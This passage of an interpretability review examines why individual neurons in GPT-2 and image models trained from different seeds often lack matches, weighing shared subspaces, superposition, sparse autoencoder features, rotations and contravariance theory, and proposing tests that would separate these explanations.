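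The evidence from GPT-2 is indirect. Non-universal neurons usually have roughly normal pre-activations. A sum of many unrelated contributions tends towards a normal distribution, so this fits a neuron that mixes many features, but not one that mixes only two or three rare ones. A signal that is active on 1 percent of tokens has a kurtosis of 98, which is 95 above that of a normal distribution. Summing n independent signals of equal size divides this excess by n, so a neuron would have to mix about 95 such signals to bring its kurtosis down to 4. A few signals that are active much of the time could also produce a low kurtosis, so kurtosis alone can't distinguish these cases.

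If many non-universal neurons each mix around a hundred features, their low correlations are unsurprising. A neuron that detects only one of those features would correlate with the mixture at just 0.1. Another neuron that mixes a hundred features would need to share about 70 of them to reach 0.7. Dravid and colleagues likewise assume in their capacity model that each network mixes the less important features in its own way.

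Partial overlap can explain a low correlation, but it doesn't explain what happens to the unmatched part of a neuron's activity. The other network may represent that part in different neurons, or not at all.

### Shared subspaces with different axes

Li and colleagues proposed that separate training runs produce the same small subspaces but with different axes. As in the earlier example of two groups of four neurons, no single pair then correlates strongly, even though both groups carry the same information and a linear map can convert one into the other.

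This explanation works only if training does not fully determine the axes, and two studies of image networks seem to disagree about whether it does. Brown and colleagues found that retraining could not undo random rotations of a network's layers, and that the damage was worse in deeper layers, even when they rotated one layer at a time, so the network needed particular axes. But neurons in trained networks matched less well than those in untrained ones at most widths, so the researchers concluded that networks do not converge on a unique set of axes.

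Khosla and Williams reached a more favourable conclusion from their own rotation test, in which soft-matching scores between seeds were highest on the original axes. They describe the axes as similar across networks, though not identical.

The two results are compatible, partly because one study used a rotated network as its baseline and the other used an untrained one. In an untrained network, many neurons may vary with a simple property of the image, such as its brightness, so almost any two of them would correlate. Training could remove more of this general similarity than it adds in specific matches, which would lower the one-to-one score even as the axes became more alike. Applying the rotation test to both the trained and the untrained pairs would show whether this happened.

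The other reason is that axes can matter without being unique. GPT-2's nonlinearity gives an exact example, because the GeLU satisfies

$$\sigma(z) = z + \sigma(-z).$$

Suppose a later layer uses $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is one direction in the hidden state. One network can compute it with a neuron whose input is $z$. Another can use a neuron whose input is $-z$ and add $z$ to its output, since the hidden state can carry $z$ past the MLP. The two neurons are negatively correlated, as calculated earlier, so the signed score does not match them. Yet neither network could have used an arbitrary direction, because a neuron whose input mixed $z$ with something else would not supply $\sigma(z)$. It is unknown how often trained networks differ in this way.

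Brown and colleagues also tried to align the axes. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks of layers into a second, and froze them. They then trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the one-to-one score substantially in both ConvNeXt, a convolutional image classifier, and a vision transformer. In ConvNeXt, freezing also made it easier to attach the later layers of one network to the early layers of the other without a conversion in between.

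This suggests that the axes in later layers depend partly on chance outcomes in the first few. If two networks settle on different axes in their early layers, every later layer has to work from different inputs. However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the axes, because the second network also inherits the first one's early features. The researchers also report averages over all layers, so the frozen blocks, which are identical by construction, may account for some of the increase. A comparable test on GPT-2 would copy the embeddings and first few layers from one model into another before training, then count universal neurons only in the later layers.

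### Features spread over several neurons

When there are more features than neurons, a linear map between two layers may fail even if both layers represent the same features. Suppose there are three rare features of equal size that are never active together, and network B represents them with two neurons, $b_1 = f_1 + f_3$ and $b_2 = f_2 + f_3$. Network A has a neuron $a = f_1 + f_2$. This neuron correlates at about 0.5 with each of B's neurons, and the best weighted sum of the two explains only a third of its variance. But $a$ can still be computed exactly from B's neurons. The active feature is $f_1$ if only $b_1$ is active, $f_2$ if only $b_2$ is active, and $f_3$ if both are equally active, so $a$ always equals $|b_1 - b_2|$.

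To compare features instead of neurons, researchers first have to recover them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $h$ from a long list of numbers $z$, most of which are zero on any given token:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is an autoencoder feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in the layer. Longon and colleagues show that if the features are sparse enough, the mixture is well-behaved and the recovery method is exact, then features recovered from two networks would match perfectly, no matter how badly the neurons match. Real autoencoders are not exact, so the prediction for real networks is only that autoencoder features should match better than neurons.

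In language models, the most direct support comes from a 2023 comparison of two one-layer transformers trained from different seeds. It paired each autoencoder feature in one model with the most correlated feature in the other, and did the same for neurons. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. Features had more candidates for a match, 4,096 compared with 512, but if chance correlations are normally distributed, this would raise the highest one by only about a fifth. A more serious concern is that some features may reflect the text more than the model. An autoencoder trained on a copy of one model with shuffled weights still found many features that respond to a single token, and any two models given the same text could share those features.

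Longon and colleagues made a similar comparison in image classifiers trained from different seeds. In a vision transformer, autoencoder features had higher soft-matching scores than the original coordinates at both depths tested, with the larger gain in the deeper layer. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, they scored higher in a deep layer but lower in an intermediate one. The researchers suggest that the intermediate layer's features were already fairly well separated, so the autoencoder's errors outweighed its benefits. They also acknowledge that an autoencoder might construct new features instead of recovering existing ones. The vision transformer's coordinates came from the MLP's output, not its hidden layer, so the transformer result doesn't concern neurons in the sense used for GPT-2.

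Autoencoders have their own random seeds, which complicates any comparison between models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one MLP of a single Pythia-160M model, using the same data in the same order and varying only the initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other autoencoder. By this measure, 42 percent of the 32,768 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30 percent of about 131,000 features. When they extended the Pythia experiment to nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the features appeared in only one.

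An autoencoder feature with no counterpart in another model may come from the autoencoder rather than the model. Before researchers conclude that two models have different features, they need to know how well two autoencoders agree on the same model. The percentages of shared features are not directly comparable with the median correlation of 0.72, because they depend on a threshold and on the direction of weights instead of activations. Smaller autoencoders shared more of their features, as did those that used an L1 penalty to keep activations sparse.

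Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to recur. They trained 96 autoencoders on the hidden state at one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature had a counterpart in about 75 percent of the others. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors. Most features recurred in either almost every autoencoder or almost none.

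The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions, and removing four times as many of them as stable features still did less damage. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and often responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Although individual unstable features rarely recurred, they occupied closely similar subspaces in different autoencoders, which resembles what Li and colleagues proposed for neurons. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, however. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the hidden state's, and a random subspace of that size would on average capture about 60 percent of the variance of any set of directions.

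### Rotated hidden states

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether one autoencoder can replace separate ones for different models. Using nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds, he trained an autoencoder on one model's hidden states, applied it to another's, and correlated each feature's activity in the two models. The mean correlation was between 0.009 and 0.075, depending on the layer. He then fitted the rotation that best aligned the second model's hidden states with the first's on the same text. After the rotation, the mean rose to between 0.25 and 0.44, and the share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8 percent to between 15 and 51 percent.

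We would expect near-zero correlations before the rotation if the hidden state has no privileged basis, because the autoencoder's feature directions would then be wrong for the second model. The increase after the rotation is good evidence that the models share much of their information. McCann also found that, after the rotation, the autoencoder's reconstructions explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance in the second model's hidden states. This is weaker evidence that the features correspond, because in a much smaller test model the autoencoder explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.

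McCann's experiment concerns the hidden state, often called the residual stream, and a rotation there has no direct effect on MLP neurons. If a rotation $R$ acts on the hidden state $x$ and on a neuron's input weights $w$, the neuron's input stays the same, because

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rx) = w\cdot x.$$

Two models could therefore have completely different hidden-state axes and identical neurons, apart from minor complications caused by layer normalisation. If models from different seeds were only rotated copies of one another, nearly every neuron would have an exact counterpart. In Pythia-160M, only 1.26 percent of neurons had even a moderately close one, so the models must differ by more than a rotation. This also fits the correlations that remain after the best rotation, which are 0.25 to 0.44, well below 1.

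### Different features in different networks

Some neurons may lack a match because the other network never learned what they detect. The small networks of Longon and colleagues illustrate this. With 32 neurons, both seeds represented nearly all 64 features. With 8 neurons, each had to leave many out, and the two shared fewer. Replacing neurons with autoencoder features raised the matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, probably because there were fewer shared features to recover.

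A language model could face the same constraint if its training text contains far more useful patterns than it can represent. Models trained from different seeds would then learn the same most valuable features but different marginal ones. Such models agree only moderately on multiple-choice questions, which is consistent with this explanation. But two models could also give different answers because they weigh the same features differently, so the disagreement does not show that their features differ.

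Researchers may also fail to find a feature in a second network only because they looked for it in the wrong form. The modular-addition networks described earlier, for example, seemed to use different circuits but turned out to have equivalent geometry.

### When single neurons should agree

*Contravariance Theory* proves that, under certain conditions, neurons in two networks must correspond. The argument is easiest to follow for ReLU neurons, whose output has a kink where the input crosses zero, because the slope changes there from 0 to 1. The next layer adds up the outputs of many neurons, and the kinks remain in the sum.

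Suppose that the inputs to one layer of network B are an affine function (a linear map plus a constant) of the corresponding inputs in network A, and that the same holds for the next layer. An affine map that loses no information cannot create or remove a kink, so every kink in A appears in B for the same inputs. Each kink lies where one neuron's input is zero. Each neuron in A therefore has a partner in B whose input crosses zero in the same places, and the two neurons' inputs are proportional.

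The argument covers only neurons that the network uses, which are those whose inputs cross zero on the data and whose outputs affect the next layer. If $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $m$ is the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of the same design could reach the same loss, then

$$\text{share of neurons with an exact match} \ge \frac{m}{d}.$$

If a task required 3,000 used neurons in a layer of 4,096, at least 73 percent would have an exact match. A harder task requires more neurons, which leaves fewer alternatives. A second theorem does not assume that both layers already agree. It shows that if networks with no redundant units agree at the last layer, their earlier layers must also agree, except for special combinations of weights that have zero probability under a random draw.

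GPT-2 medium clearly does not meet all these conditions. It has 1,253 universal neurons, an average of 52 per layer. If the theorem applied exactly and the score detected every match, the model's task would need no more than about 52 of the 4,096 neurons in a typical layer, which is hard to believe. A signed correlation would miss ReLU partners with opposite signs, which the theorem allows. But if matches were equally likely to have either sign, counting these would only double the number.

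The requirement that corresponding layers be related by an affine map is probably a bigger problem than the choice of nonlinearity. The proofs cover the ReLU and the softplus, a smooth version of it, and *Contravariance Theory* describes an extension to the GeLU as likely. But McCann's results suggest that hidden states in small Pythia models are related only approximately, although a general affine map could fit them better than a rotation. An approximate version of the theorem lowers the guaranteed share of matches from $m/d$ by a penalty that grows with the square of the error. The penalty also depends on a constant that nobody has yet calculated for a standard architecture, so the guaranteed share in GPT-2 could be zero.

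GPT-2 may also be too redundant, since it has many near-duplicate neurons. A network that could do without some of its neurons has more freedom in how it arranges the others. *Contravariance Theory* argues that $m/d$ is probably not tiny in language models, since larger models keep reaching lower losses. But this shows only that extra neurons are useful, not that a layer needs most of its neurons. To estimate $m/d$ directly, researchers would have to narrow one layer, retrain the model and find the width at which its loss begins to rise.

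The same work reproduces a result from Thobani and colleagues (2025) that bears on whether neurons lack matches because networks learn different features or because they represent the same features along different axes. They compared AlexNet-like image classifiers trained from different seeds. A linear map predicted one network's activations from the other's almost perfectly before each nonlinearity. The prediction was much worse after the nonlinearity but recovered before the next one. If the networks' axes matched, the nonlinearity would affect both alike and the prediction would not worsen in this way. The classifiers therefore seem to have had nearly the same information at each stage but processed it along different axes, with the next layer discarding much of the difference. Whether the hidden layers of GPT-2's MLPs follow this pattern is an open question.

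### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations imply different answers about how well one model's activations can predict an unmatched neuron in another. Researchers could test this on held-out text with three predictors: the best single neuron, a weighted sum of neurons, and a weighted sum of autoencoder features.

| Cause of the missing match | Best single neuron | Sum of neurons | Sum of autoencoder features |
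|---|---|---|---|
| Different axes in a shared subspace | Weak | Strong | No better than neurons |
| Same features, spread differently | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Different features | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Longon and colleagues ran part of this test on image classifiers. One network's autoencoder features generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did, which supports the idea that the networks have the same features in different arrangements. But predicting one network's autoencoder features from the other's worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons, perhaps because the errors of the two autoencoders added up. None of these studies tried all three predictors on the unmatched neurons of GPT-2.

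Partial overlap needs a separate test because it can occur alongside any of the three causes in the table. If two neurons both respond to years but differ in everything else, their activations should agree closely on text where only years activate either neuron, and diverge on other text. Researchers could group the text by the features present and compute the correlation within each group. If a pair's moderate correlation came from a vague common signal instead, it would not differ between groups in this way.

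The predictions also need controls. A layer with thousands of neurons may contain enough information about the current token to reconstruct a single-token neuron, even if no group of neurons in the layer corresponds to it. Repeating the test with an untrained model would show how much of the prediction comes from the input alone, and limiting the number of neurons in the sum would make such reconstruction harder. For autoencoder features, training a second autoencoder on the same model would show how much agreement is possible when the model's features are the same.

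Finally, researchers could replace a neuron's activations in one model with the values predicted from the other and measure the change in loss. If the loss barely rose, the part of the neuron's activity that the prediction missed would have little effect on the first model's output. If the loss rose sharply, that part would be useful, and the more likely explanation for the lack of a close match would be that the two models learned different features.
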